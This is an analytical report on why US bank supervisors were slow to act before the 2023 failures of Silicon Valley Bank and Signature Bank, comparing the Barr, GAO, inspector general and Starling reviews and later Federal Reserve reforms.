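The comparison with similar banks needs some care because ten of the 31 findings dated from October 2022 or later, which left the bank less than six months to fix them. The number also rose because a larger team was examining the bank more thoroughly. The high count therefore partly reflects examiners catching up after years of light supervision, rather than the bank ignoring its supervisors.

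### Findings about process and findings about exposure

A supervisory finding can address process, requiring a bank to measure or manage a risk better, or exposure, requiring it to take less of the risk or hold more capital or cash against it. Michelle Bowman, who heads supervision at the Federal Reserve, argued in an October 2026 speech that none of the 54 findings had required Silicon Valley Bank to address its core financial risks. She was presenting a new independent assessment of the case, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*.

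The wording of the open findings supports her. The April 2023 review's summary of one November 2021 MRA says that the primary scenario in the bank's internal liquidity stress test "does not sufficiently stress liquidity exposures." The bank could comply by designing a harsher test, without holding more cash. The summary of a May 2022 MRIA says that the "existing risk-management program is not effective," which the bank could address with new staff, policies and reports. The summary of the November 2022 MRA begins, "SVBFG's interest-rate risk simulations are unreliable." That finding required a better model but allowed the bank to keep the same bonds.

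A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) made the same criticism soon after the failure, calling this style of supervision "examination-as-management consulting." The witness argued that tougher supervision would not be enough unless examiners focused on the core financial risks. The Federal Reserve OIG also found that the large-bank team had concentrated on risk management and paid too little attention to the bank's worsening finances.

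Findings about process can still be useful, because a bank that measures a risk properly may discover that it is taking too much. Silicon Valley Bank built a new liquidity stress test because examiners told it to, and the test revealed a shortfall of $18 billion. Supervisors could then have required the bank to close the gap by a set date, but they accepted its plan to arrange more ways to borrow by the end of the year.

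Supervisors had another opportunity to act in May 2022, when, according to the Federal Reserve, the governance findings were serious enough to justify an enforcement action limiting the bank's risk-taking until it repaired its controls. That limit would have reduced the danger while the bank spent months or years rebuilding its risk management.

Requiring extra capital or liquidity would also have departed from normal practice. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, highlights a passage in the cover letter to the review by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision. Barr acknowledged that the Federal Reserve generally did not require more capital or liquidity from a firm with inadequate risk management or governance, and wrote that this needed to change in appropriate cases.

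Examiners have reasons to prefer findings about process. They can show that a model was wrong, but ordering a bank to sell bonds requires them to judge where interest rates are going and makes them partly responsible for the bank's profits. When a bank has weak controls and a large exposure, however, it may fail before the controls are repaired.

### The run

On March 8, 2023, the parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of its available-for-sale bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. Officials told the inspector general that the company would have done better to raise the capital before announcing it. Another California bank, Silvergate, announced the same day that it would close.

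The bank's customers began to speculate on social media about whether it was solvent. On March 9 they withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. By that evening the bank had a negative cash balance of about $958 million, according to testimony by Hewlett (2023), the California official whose department closed the bank. Requests to withdraw another $100 billion were waiting for the next day, which would have brought the total to about 85 percent of deposits. By comparison, Wachovia, a much larger bank, lost about $10 billion over eight days in 2008.

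The bank still owned many government-backed bonds, but it could not borrow against them fast enough. The Federal Reserve lends to banks through its discount window if they pledge assets as security. The bank had pledged few assets there and had not tested the process in 2022. On its last day, it could not move bonds quickly enough from the institutions that held them. Examiners had criticized its testing of emergency funding sources in November 2021, and the bank had only partly fixed the problem. The Federal Reserve concluded that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made the failure more orderly.

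California regulators closed the bank on the morning of Friday, March 10, and appointed the FDIC as receiver. At the time, the bank's composite rating was 3, which means failure is unlikely, and its scores for liquidity and interest-rate sensitivity were both 2, or satisfactory. On March 12, the government announced that it would protect all the bank's depositors, including the uninsured.

In 2025, the FDIC sued 17 former directors and officers of the bank for negligence and breach of duty. The Federal Reserve had imposed no penalties on them by March 2026, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The FDIC first estimated that the failure would cost the insurance fund about $20 billion, then lowered the estimate to $16.1 billion in May 2023.

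## Why the Federal Reserve was slow at Silicon Valley Bank: the competing reviews

Official reviewers agree that Federal Reserve supervisors knew of serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank and acted on them too slowly, but they disagree about why. Michael Barr, who headed supervision at the Federal Reserve from July 2022 to February 2025, partly blamed the lighter rules and milder supervisory stance that followed a 2018 law. Starling, a consulting firm the Federal Reserve hired under his successor, Michelle Bowman, found that neither caused the delay and instead blamed a long-standing fear of acting and confusion over who could make decisions.

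Much of the disagreement arises because the reviews focus on different periods. The changes of 2018 and 2019 help explain why supervisors found the bank's problems so late, but they explain much less about the 16 months between the first liquidity findings, in November 2021, and the failure.

### Who reviewed the case, and on what evidence

Barr's review came out on April 28, 2023, the same day as a preliminary report by GAO. The Federal Reserve's inspector general followed in September 2023, and GAO published a second report in March 2024. Bowman announced Starling's first findings in September 2026.

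| Review | Subject | Main evidence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barr, April 2023 | Rules and supervision for the bank, 2017 to March 8, 2023 | Supervisory records, internal messages, staff interviews | In full, with more than two dozen supervisory documents |
| GAO, April 2023 | What the agencies did before the March 2023 failures | Agency records and interviews | In full |
| Inspector general, September 2023 | Causes of the loss to the insurance fund; supervision from January 2018 to March 2023 | Supervisory records and interviews | In full |
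| GAO, March 2024 | How the Federal Reserve and the FDIC escalate concerns | Agency procedures and examination records | In full |
| Starling, first report, September 2026 | Why the Federal Reserve did not act promptly | Earlier reviews and what officials knew at the time | Findings announced in a speech; full text withheld at first |
| Starling, second report, November 2026 | The same | Interviews with current and former officials | Issued on November 30 |

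Barr's review stops two days before the bank closed. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) explains that the review leaves out the closure and the government's decision to protect all depositors.

Starling has a broader assignment. According to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the firm is to study all the 2023 failures, focusing mainly on Silicon Valley Bank, and identify what kept the Federal Reserve from spotting the deficiencies or acting on them promptly.

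The Federal Reserve did not release the full report when Bowman announced the first findings on September 18. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that Starling's co-founder Erich Hoefer said the firm could not share it without its client's permission. By mid-October Bowman was referring to a newly released assessment, so the Federal Reserve had probably published some written version by then. Starling plans four reports in all. The last is due in early 2027, with expert assessments and policy recommendations to follow, according to *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

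### Barr's explanation

Barr's staff mainly blamed the bank's directors and managers for the failure. The Federal Reserve attributed the supervisors' slowness to the late application of stricter standards as the bank grew, the resources devoted to supervising it, and an approach that favored reaching consensus and gathering more evidence while the bank deteriorated. It also cited a shift in the stance of supervision policy, which the pandemic amplified.

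In interviews for the review, staff repeatedly described that shift as pressure to reduce the burden on banks, to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion, and to show that they had treated the bank fairly. No written policy required this, but staff inferred it from internal discussions and from how colleagues behaved. They therefore collected more evidence before issuing findings or seeking enforcement, and sometimes took no action.

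The events of November 2021 fit that description. Officials asked for more evidence before they would lower the bank's liquidity score, and the downgrade came nine months later.

Barr's staff also described how the rules discouraged action. After Silicon Valley Bank passed $100 billion in assets, it had a long transition period before it had to meet the standards for large banks. According to the Federal Reserve, supervisors did not want to appear to apply those standards early, given directives from policymakers. Barr concluded that the tailoring of rules and the change in supervisory stance had impeded supervision through lower standards, more complexity and "a less assertive supervisory approach" (quoted in RegReport, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

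### The inspector general and GAO

The law required the inspector general to review the failure because of its cost to the insurance fund. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023) concluded that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth and complexity. It recommended changes in areas such as how the Federal Reserve plans examinations of regional banks and moves a growing bank to the large-bank portfolio. The Board accepted the recommendations. The Federal Reserve could have made all these changes without a change in the law.

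GAO's preliminary report found that supervisors had identified the bank's problems but had not escalated them in time. In its 2024 report, GAO traced part of the delay to the Federal Reserve's written procedures, which often lacked clear and specific criteria for taking stronger action, so examiners had to argue each case afresh. GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve adopt such criteria and asked Congress to consider triggers for mandatory action based on unsafe practices instead of capital, much as it had proposed before the prompt corrective action law of 1991.

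GAO's explanation is compatible with both Barr's and Starling's. A written criterion protects an examiner who is afraid of being wrong, and it leaves less to judgment when it is unclear who decides. GAO's explanation is also easy to check because anyone can read the procedures, whereas a culture has to be inferred from what people say about it.

### Starling's explanation

Bowman presented Starling's first findings in London. According to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026), Starling attributed the failure to unrealized bond losses larger than the bank's capital, a deposit base prone to runs, and poor preparation for borrowing from the Federal Reserve. Supervisory staff knew or should have known of these vulnerabilities by March 2022 and did not push the bank to reduce them.

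Starling gave two main reasons. Staff thought it safer for themselves to do nothing unless they were certain that acting was right, and they did not know who could approve a measure because responsibility, authority and accountability did not match. The first reason is plausible because examiners face lopsided incentives. Suppose an examiner thinks that a bank has a one in five chance of failing if nobody intervenes. Intervening may be well worth it for the insurance fund, but in four cases out of five the bank would have survived anyway, and the examiner would have an angry bank and no proof of having been right. If the examiner waits and the bank fails, many other people share the blame.

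Starling's second report describes a different problem. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026), Bowman testified that supervisors had done a great deal, but none of it resolved the bank's vulnerabilities. Starling attributed this to the division of responsibility and authority between the Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks. It also found that these difficulties kept recurring, regardless of the officials or policy positions involved.

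The first report's complaint that supervisors failed to act and the second's account of how much they did can both be right. None of the 54 findings required the bank to shorten the maturities of its bonds or restructure those it meant to hold to maturity, as Bowman said in a speech reported in EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks* (2026). Examiners may have favored findings about process because they feared being wrong and such findings are safer for them.

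Starling also concluded that social media neither triggered nor sped up the run. Charles River Associates, a consulting firm Starling commissioned, found that 96 percent of social media activity about the run appeared after the failure had become inevitable. Barr's review had named social media as a factor in the run's speed, as had Bowman in 2023, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Governor Bowman Seeks "Targeted Change" Rather than Wholesale Reform*. The 96 percent figure shows that most of the public discussion came too late to matter, but it does not rule out an effect from the early posts and provides little evidence about private messages between investors and the companies they funded. Whatever its cause, the two-day run cannot explain why supervisors had been slow for the previous year.

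### March 2022 or June 2022?

Bowman has given two accounts of when supervisors knew about the bank's problems. In September she said that staff "knew, or should have known" by March 2022, a year before the failure. According to EconoTimes, she said in October that officials had known of the bank's interest-rate and liquidity risks for at least nine full months before it failed, which means since about June 10, 2022, at the latest. Both statements can be true, because "at least nine months" is a minimum and "should have known" includes what staff overlooked. But the two dates lead to different conclusions about what supervisors could still have done.

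The record supports June better than March as the date when supervisors actually knew of the bank's problems. By June, examiners had issued their governance findings, and that month the Board's surveillance team named the bank's parent among the firms with the largest unrealized bond losses. In March, examiners had the six liquidity findings from the previous November and the bank's repeated breaches of its long-term interest-rate limit, but interest rates had only begun to rise.

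A rough calculation shows how far the losses had gone. Medium-term Treasury yields rose by about one percentage point in the first quarter of 2022. With $98 billion of held-to-maturity bonds and a duration of about 5.7 years, the added loss was:

$98 billion × 5.7 × 1 percent ≈ $5.6 billion

Together with the $1.3 billion loss at the end of 2021, that makes about $7 billion, less than half of the bank's equity. Staff could therefore have known in March 2022 that the bank was badly exposed. But they could not yet have seen losses larger than its capital, which Starling counts among the causes of the failure, because losses reached that level only later that year.

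March was still a much better time to act, because the bank was only starting to remove its hedges and could have kept them at little immediate cost. By autumn, selling long-term bonds would have meant taking the loss, so the bank would have needed new capital first.

On both dates, the Board had no vice chair for supervision, the member who leads this work. Randal Quarles had left the post in October 2021, and Barr took over in July 2022.

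### Did the 2018 law and the changes that followed delay action?

Until May 2018, the Federal Reserve had to apply stricter standards to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress then raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve keep stricter standards for groups with $100 billion or more. In 2019, the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into categories and lightened the requirements for most of those with between $100 billion and $250 billion, going beyond the relief that Congress had required.

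Bowman's wording blurs the difference between preventing supervisors from acting and slowing them down. "The delays in supervisory action were not caused by the regulatory tailoring mandate," she said in London, referring to what the law required. In October, she said the assessment had also rejected the view that regulatory changes prevented the Federal Reserve from acting. Barr's staff had argued only that the changes impeded supervisors. Supervisors had the legal power to act throughout. Whether the changes made them slower depends on three separate claims: that the rules became weaker, that the bank entered stricter supervision later, and that the supervisory culture changed.

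**Weaker rules.** Under the earlier, stricter rules, the bank's regulatory capital would have been $1.9 billion lower in December 2022. The bank would also have had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio, which compares liquid assets with expected outflows over 30 days of stress. Barr's staff estimated that it would have fallen short by about 9 percent in December 2022 and 17 percent in February 2023.

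A shortfall of that kind would have given examiners a clear breach to cite, and at Washington Mutual examiners took formal action only where they had one. But at Silicon Valley Bank supervisors already had two apparent breaches and cited neither. The bank had no chief risk officer for most of 2022, and it failed the 30-day liquidity test that had become binding on July 1. A third breach might have added pressure, but because supervisors hadn't cited the first two, there is little reason to think they would have acted on it promptly.

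The earlier rules would not have addressed the largest danger either. Losses on held-to-maturity bonds stayed out of regulatory capital under both sets of rules. The liquidity coverage ratio does not limit the maturity of government bonds or a bank's exposure to rising rates. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have faced the Federal Reserve's own stress test sooner, but the severe scenarios in those years assumed falling interest rates. The weaker rules left the bank somewhat less protected, but they account for little of the delay after 2021.

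The evidence that tailoring caused delay is strongest for Silicon Valley Bank's later entry into stricter supervision. In July 2018, the Federal Reserve raised the size limit for its regional portfolio, which delayed the bank's move to the large-bank examiners by at least three years. Those examiners issued six liquidity findings within 11 weeks of arriving.

The Federal Reserve's new team began its first examination of Silicon Valley Bank in August 2021. When the bank failed 19 months later, a memorandum of understanding was still in draft. If the team had started three years earlier and worked just as slowly, it would have reached the same stage in March 2020, before the bank bought most of its bonds. Even at that pace, the process could have been in time.

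That estimate is optimistic because the bank was smaller in 2018 and examiners might have found less to criticize. As far as is known, the memorandum did not cover interest-rate risk. The regional examiners could also have caught the faults in the liquidity stress test themselves. The higher limit removed a second review that would probably have helped, but it did not stop the regional staff from scrutinizing the bank more closely.

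Starling's findings do not refute this claim, because they concern what supervisors did once they knew, or should have known, in 2022, when the bank had already been in the large-bank portfolio for a year.

Barr's evidence for a changed culture consists mainly of what staff said in interviews. Some of Quarles's public statements also support the claim, including a January 2020 speech in which he favored limiting matters requiring attention (MRAs) to violations of law and material threats to a bank's safety. The claim also fits what happened in 2021, during his tenure, when examiners dropped a planned enforcement action over Silicon Valley Bank's information technology after consulting officials in Washington and California.

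Bowman replies that Quarles left in October 2021, before the bank's vulnerabilities became most apparent. That weakens the case against him personally, but staff who have learned to expect little support for tough measures may not change their habits as soon as an official leaves. Nobody replaced Quarles for nine months, and examiners kept asking for evidence.

Two other facts are stronger evidence against a change in 2018 as the main cause. First, the memorandum stalled from August 2022 to March 2023, under Barr, who favored stronger supervision. Second, the complaints predate tailoring. As bankregblog points out, Barr acknowledges near the end of his own review that such concerns were not new, and he refers to evaluations made after the 2008 crisis. In one of these, a 2009 report for the New York Reserve Bank, Columbia University professor David Beim found that staff were afraid to speak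 up and that seeking consensus slowed and weakened decisions.

The evidence therefore fits an old habit of caution that the Federal Reserve's stance after 2018 probably reinforced. How much the stance added is unknown. Measuring it would require comparing how long the Federal Reserve took to escalate similar problems at similar banks before and after 2018. Staff recollections collected after a failure can't show this, partly because people under criticism have a reason to say that policy kept them from acting.

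American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* raises a different objection to Barr's emphasis on tailoring, arguing that he overlooked inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate increases. Higher rates explain why the bonds lost value, but they affected every bank at the same time and made it more urgent for supervisors to act.

### Who could decide?

Congress gave the job of supervising banks to the Board, which delegates much of it to the Reserve Banks. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank worked for the San Francisco Reserve Bank but consulted Board staff on ratings, violations and enforcement. Many offices therefore had to take part in preparing the memorandum of understanding, and they had still not delivered it after more than seven months.

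Even the authority of the vice chair for supervision is in dispute. By law, this official recommends policy to the Board and oversees supervision, but the statute does not specify whether overseeing includes the power to give orders to a Reserve Bank. According to Bowman's testimony, Starling found that three of the four people who had held the post or performed its functions described its authority in executive terms. The fourth used federated terms, which suggests authority shared among the Board and the Reserve Banks.

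Divided authority explains the unfinished memorandum and the nine-month downgrade well, but it explains the handling of interest-rate risk less well. Examiners noticed that the bank was exceeding its own limits in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and responded with advice or spoken observations. The Federal Reserve's account of those examinations does not mention officials elsewhere rejecting a proposal for a formal finding, so the examiners themselves seem to have judged the risk too mild for one. OTS had one director in charge and was even slower at Washington Mutual, so a single line of command does not guarantee speed.

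### The reviewers' independence

Barr reviewed Federal Reserve supervision that he himself had led for the last eight months before the failure. In May 2023 Bowman called for an outside investigation to remove the doubts that may surround a self-assessment "prepared and reviewed by a single member of the Board of Governors," according to American Banker's *Fed's Bowman*. She wanted a review that covered a longer period before and after the failure and a wider range of topics. She repeated the call in a June speech, *Responsive and responsible bank regulation and supervision* (Bowman, 2023). In October she added that the internal reviews had not reached fully consistent conclusions and that the Federal Reserve needed better data before it changed its rules, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed’s Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023).

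Some of these objections are sound, since Barr's staff had less than seven weeks and their review ends before the closure. But in November 2026 Bowman went further and said that the earlier reviews had not examined shortcomings in the Federal Reserve's supervisory approach. That is hard to accept, because Barr's staff had named supervisors' consensus-seeking, accumulation of evidence and weak follow-up as causes. The Federal Reserve itself acknowledges, on its page about the Starling review, that Barr's review highlighted areas where supervisors fell short.

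Starling has a similar problem with independence. A June 2026 letter to Bowman, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), says the firm appears to be deeply connected to Quarles. It describes Quarles as the architect of the 2019 rules and notes that Bowman voted for them. This matters because Starling later cleared both the tailoring mandate and Quarles's directives. Stephen Scott, who leads the work at Starling, says it is about "facts, not politics" (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*).

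Bowman had also stated a view before the review was finished. On the day in March 2026 that she announced the Federal Reserve had hired an outside reviewer, she called the case "really a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). Few people would disagree with that description, but because the Federal Reserve is the reviewer's client, her stating it at the start makes it harder for the reviewer to appear neutral.

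Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, questioned the need for the review in a July letter to the Federal Reserve's inspector general, which the committee published. She suggested that a new review after at least three earlier ones might count as government waste. She added that Starling had reportedly asked for two extensions and was trying to renegotiate its contract on better terms. After the September findings, she called the report "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history" and said it was meant to prepare the way for deregulation.

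The complaint about duplication had some merit in September. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the first report as an assessment of the conclusions of three earlier government reviews. The complaint is weaker now because Starling conducted its own interviews for the second report. Starling in turn criticized two international bodies, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the Financial Stability Board, for repeating language from early US reports almost word for word without checking it. If Starling is right, their agreement with Barr is not independent support for his conclusions.

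Given these conflicts of interest, each side is most credible where its findings run against its own interest. Barr admitted that his agency's supervisors had failed, Starling blamed the organization that was paying it, and the reviews largely agree on these points. The finding on tailoring calls for the most caution, because Barr had opposed the policy and Bowman had voted for it. The dispute also remains political. Barr still sits on the Board, with a term that runs until January 2032, and *硅谷银行倒闭事件最新审查出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 东方财富网, says the new findings are likely to start a debate about his performance as vice chair.

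### What Barr changed and what he left undone

Barr promised to improve the "speed, force, and agility of supervision," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *‘Unflinching’ Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank’s downfall*. He planned for examiners to escalate problems sooner and, when appropriate, to require more capital or liquidity from a bank with weak management. He also wanted to revisit the tailored rules. In July 2023, the agencies proposed that all banks with at least $100 billion in assets count gains and losses on available-for-sale bonds in their regulatory capital.

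Little of this was settled when Barr stepped down as vice chair for supervision in February 2025 to avoid a dispute over the position. In a March 2024 report, almost a year after his review, GAO still asked the Federal Reserve for clear escalation criteria. The agencies had not finalized the capital proposal by the time he left.

### Bowman's reforms

Bowman reached a similar conclusion about speed but nearly the opposite one about rules. In supervisory operating principles published in autumn 2025, the Federal Reserve told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and paperwork. Bowman linked the principles to Silicon Valley Bank in a speech summarized by Starling Insights, the consulting firm's own publication. She thought the old approach had led examiners there to overlook or downplay the risks that brought the bank down.

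These reforms began well before Starling's findings. In January, two months before she announced the outside review, Bowman (2026) described the changes made since mid-2025 in her speech *Modernizing supervision and regulation*. The Federal Reserve revised the principles in 2026 to add lessons from the 2023 failures, but the general direction was already set. The findings may still support that direction, but they could hardly have prompted it.

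The revised principles' emphasis on financial risk fits the record at Silicon Valley Bank, where only one of the open findings concerned interest rates. Other parts fit less well, such as the instruction that examiners rely on a bank's internal auditors where these are effective. Silicon Valley Bank's internal audit received its own MRIA in May 2022, and until then examiners might have relied on inadequate work under that instruction.

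The OCC and FDIC rule and the Federal Reserve's comparable guidance set new standards for formal findings, which should reduce the number of minor findings and leave more time for serious ones. But Federal Reserve examiners must now see a significant probability of significant harm before they issue an MRA. That is a higher burden of proof, which Barr's staff named as a cause of delay. Starling found that examiners were already reluctant to act unless they were certain, and a stricter test could make them more so. The Federal Reserve has introduced "observations" as a milder option, but examiners at Silicon Valley Bank already had a milder option for interest-rate risk and used it for more than two years.

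Bowman is also cutting the Board's supervision division by about 30 percent, a reduction the Federal Reserve announced in October 2025. With a smaller staff in Washington, fewer people may have to approve each step, which would help if divided authority was the problem. But Barr's staff had counted resources among the causes of delay, reporting that supervision staff across the Federal Reserve fell by 3 percent from 2016 to 2022 while banks' assets grew by 37 percent. The Board's division also did useful work on this case. Its surveillance team flagged the bond losses in June 2022, five months before the examiners issued a finding on interest-rate risk.

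In response to Starling, the Federal Reserve now requires examination teams to report directly to the leaders of supervision each month on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. This should help when doubts would otherwise stay within the team. But at Silicon Valley Bank, several of the main doubts had already reached senior officials, who heard the case for lower ratings in November 2021, decided to wait, and received a memorandum on the bank's liquidity in December 2022. A monthly report would have made a difference only if someone had been required to answer it by a set date.

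The reorganization into five regions addresses authority more directly. Bowman says regional leaders will have clearer lines of accountability while local teams keep their expertise and relationships with banks. The Federal Reserve is also examining its committees and other internal processes that can delay decisions. If the reorganization makes one person responsible for finishing a memorandum, it would remove an obstacle that existed in this case. The reorganization does not settle what the law allows the vice chair to order, and a later vice chair who disagrees with it could reverse much of it.

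### What is known about the effects

There is little evidence yet on whether any of these changes make supervisors act sooner. The operating principles are about a year old, the monthly reports began only this autumn, and the reorganization is still under way. In June, Bowman listed supervisory reforms among the main subjects of her testimony to a House committee (Bowman 2026, *Supervision and regulation*). In her November 30 testimony, she described what the new structure is intended to achieve.

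The most useful evidence would be how long supervisors take to move from a finding to a lower rating to an enforcement action, compared across banks and years. The Federal Reserve has those dates and could publish averages without naming any bank. The number of open findings, which it already publishes, is a poor substitute because it will probably fall under the new standards whether or not banks become safer. At Washington Mutual, serious findings fell while the bank took on more risk.

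## Signature Bank, First Republic and Credit Suisse: failures in 2023 under other supervisors

In 2023, the FDIC and the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), like the Federal Reserve, failed to get banks' problems fixed in time. The FDIC was the primary supervisor of Signature Bank in New York and First Republic Bank in San Francisco, and FINMA supervised Credit Suisse. All three banks collapsed within eight weeks of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. FDIC examiners warned Signature about the same weakness year after year but took no enforcement action over it. At First Republic, they badly underestimated the main danger. FINMA took formal action against Credit Suisse many times, but the bank's managers did not change course.

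### Signature Bank: the same warning every year

Signature opened in 2001 and used large deposits from mid-sized companies to fund commercial property loans. From 2018 it also sought business from private equity funds and cryptocurrency firms. Its assets grew from $50.6 billion at the end of 2019 to $118.4 billion two years later. By then 92 percent of its deposits were uninsured, and about 60 customers, each with more than $250 million at the bank, held about 40 percent of total deposits.

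The FDIC and New York State examined Signature Bank jointly. The FDIC calls its findings supervisory recommendations and labels the most important ones "matters requiring board attention." When Signature failed, it had 49 open recommendations and three open matters requiring board attention, according to the FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* (2023). The table tracks the yearly liquidity review, with dates from the FDIC's internal review (2023).

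| Review began | Letter to the bank | Days between | Assets at year-end (billions) | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2018 | July 1, 2019 | 252 | $47.4 | The bank keeps breaching its own board's liquidity limits |
| October 21, 2019 | July 6, 2020 | 259 | $50.6 | Emergency funding plan inadequate; liquidity score lowered from 2 to 3 |
| November 30, 2020 | July 9, 2021 | 221 | $73.9 | Weaknesses in planning and internal controls remain |
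| November 8, 2021 | July 28, 2022 | 262 | $118.4 | Emergency funding plan not updated since the 2019 review |
| October 3, 2022 | None before the failure | 160 days to the failure | $110.4 | In draft: stress-test assumptions still undeveloped |

The FDIC expects examiners to finish a review and discuss it with the bank within 50 to 60 days, and to send the letter within 45 days after that. All four letters took at least twice that long. The Federal Reserve's large-bank team, by comparison, sent Silicon Valley Bank its first liquidity letter after 11 weeks.

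Signature's managers did some of what examiners asked. They installed a better liquidity model in 2021, and the number of open liquidity recommendations fell from 18 to 11. But they never produced an adequate emergency funding plan, and the examiners' finding about it stayed open until the bank failed. They also let deposits from cryptocurrency firms grow past the bank's own limit of 10 percent of assets in 2021, and in December of that year the bank raised the limit to 35 percent.

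FDIC staff told reviewers that Signature's executives were generally dismissive. The executives sometimes sent junior employees to meetings until the FDIC specified who had to attend. When examiners gave them a paper on how uninsured deposits had contributed to the failures of Washington Mutual and IndyMac, they stressed how different Signature was. They believed that customers with long personal relationships with the bank would stay, but had little evidence for this.

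On Friday, March 10, 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank closed, Signature's customers asked to withdraw 20 percent of its deposits. The bank could not quickly work out how much it needed to borrow, approached its Federal Home Loan Bank too late in the day, and had pledged too little collateral at the Federal Reserve. Axios' *Signature Bank had liquidity problems years before collapse, regulator says* (2023) recounts that officials kept the Federal Reserve's payment system open four and a half extra hours so that Signature could avoid a default. The bank had also counted on borrowing against its loans to private equity funds, but the New York Reserve Bank had refused those loans as collateral because many of the funds had foreign investors.

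By Sunday the FDIC estimated that Signature had at most $3 billion available to meet as much as $7.9 billion of withdrawals due on Monday. The New York State Department of Financial Services (2023) closed the bank because Signature could not present a credible plan for opening on Monday. The failure cost the insurance fund about $2.4 billion.

Examiners' findings at Signature, like most of those at Silicon Valley Bank, concerned process. Examiners did not require the bank to hold fewer uninsured deposits, which would have meant abandoning its business model. But the lack of one process, an emergency plan for raising cash, hurt Signature directly. The FDIC OIG thought that stronger pressure to fix this might have reduced or eliminated the loss. That is plausible for the first weekend, but with 90 percent of deposits uninsured, a good plan might only have given the bank more time.

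### The downgrade that never came

Signature's composite and management ratings were both 2 from 2017 until March 2023. The FDIC lowered both to 5 on March 11, the day before the bank closed.

Under FDIC procedures, staff should consider a memorandum of understanding for any bank with a composite rating of 3. Because the bank's composite was better than that, staff did not consider enforcement even after its liquidity score fell. The FDIC's internal reviewers concluded that it would have been prudent to lower the management score in the second half of 2021, which would probably have lowered the composite too. The agency's New York office reached much the same view in its own review after the failure.

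In late 2022, a specialist at FDIC headquarters read the draft of Signature's annual examination report and argued for downgrading the bank's management score from 2 to 3. He wrote that the bank had grown fast without adequate risk management and that many recommendations from 2018 and 2019 were still open. Senior officials considered his argument in December but kept the score at 2. They later explained that the bank was raising capital and holding new deposits in cash. They also expected several reviews then in progress to justify a downgrade in the next annual report.

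The point about cash was out of date because the report rated Signature as of December 31, 2021, when the bank held $29.8 billion in cash. By the end of 2022 it held $6.1 billion. FDIC rules allowed officials to change a rating at any time during the year but did not specify what circumstances called for a change, and officials preferred to finish the scheduled reports first. They constantly discussed the planned downgrade among themselves but never told the bank about it.

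As at Washington Mutual, the FDIC's own scale for risk to the insurance fund gave an earlier warning. Signature was graded C, meaning heightened risk, from 2017. A headquarters analyst recommended a D for the second quarter of 2022. The New York office disagreed, but gave the bank a D for the third quarter. These grades had little effect on examinations, and an examiner in charge told the FDIC OIG that examiners did not look at the reports during a review.

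The FDIC took one enforcement action against Signature in these years. It was an informal action on anti-money-laundering controls and lasted from 2016 to June 2018. When the bank failed, officials were considering a consent order on the same subject and a separate action on liquidity. Before OTS took any binding action on Washington Mutual's lending, it had likewise ordered that bank to improve its anti-money-laundering controls.

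### Late letters and empty posts

In March 2022, the FDIC sent a group of senior examiners to review how Signature was governed. They found that individuals or small groups of executives often made major decisions without following the bank's procedures, and that the bank did not properly track its unresolved problems. They reported these findings to managers and several directors in May. The FDIC sent its letter about the findings 249 days later, on January 23, 2023.

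The New York office had held the letter back because it wanted to issue the previous year's annual report first. That report came out on December 13, 2022, 347 days after the date it described. The median for large banks was 167 days. The report rated oversight by the board and senior managers satisfactory, but the letter, issued 41 days later, said governance needed improvement. In February 2023, two directors complained that the letter was much harsher than what managers had told them after the May meeting. The bank's written response was due on March 9, but the bank asked for more time. It failed on March 12.

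Delays of this kind were common at Signature. The FDIC sent 36 letters on individual reviews from 2017 onward, 17 of them at least 250 days after the review started. It also canceled or postponed 14 reviews planned for 2017 through 2021, about 30 percent of the total. One of these, planned for 2020, covered lending to private equity funds. Signature's loans to such funds grew from $4 billion at the start of 2020 to $31 billion in June 2022, and they included the loans that the New York Reserve Bank would not accept.

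FDIC officials blamed most of the canceled reviews on a shortage of examiners. The team assigned to Signature had three authorized positions in 2017, five from 2018 through 2021, seven in 2022 and nine for 2023. It had at least one vacancy 60 percent of the time, and 17 different people served on it. When the examiner in charge finished a five-year term in 2021, the FDIC advertised the post twice and found no qualified applicant. A supervisor filled in during 2022 while keeping his existing job.

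From 2020, an average of 40 percent of the 61 positions for large-bank examiners across the FDIC's New York region were vacant or filled by temporary staff. At seven of the region's 13 large banks, more than a third of the examination hours planned for 2023 were assigned to vacant posts. Officials attributed the vacancies to the cost of living in New York, better pay at other agencies and private firms, and easier jobs at the same grade elsewhere in the FDIC. The regional office had raised the problem with headquarters repeatedly since 2020.

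Vacancies explain much of the delay. Temporary examiners needed about six months to learn a bank of this size, and supervisors had to rewrite weak drafts. Vacancies also affected what the FDIC found. In 2022, an experienced group identified governance problems that officials thought had probably existed for years.

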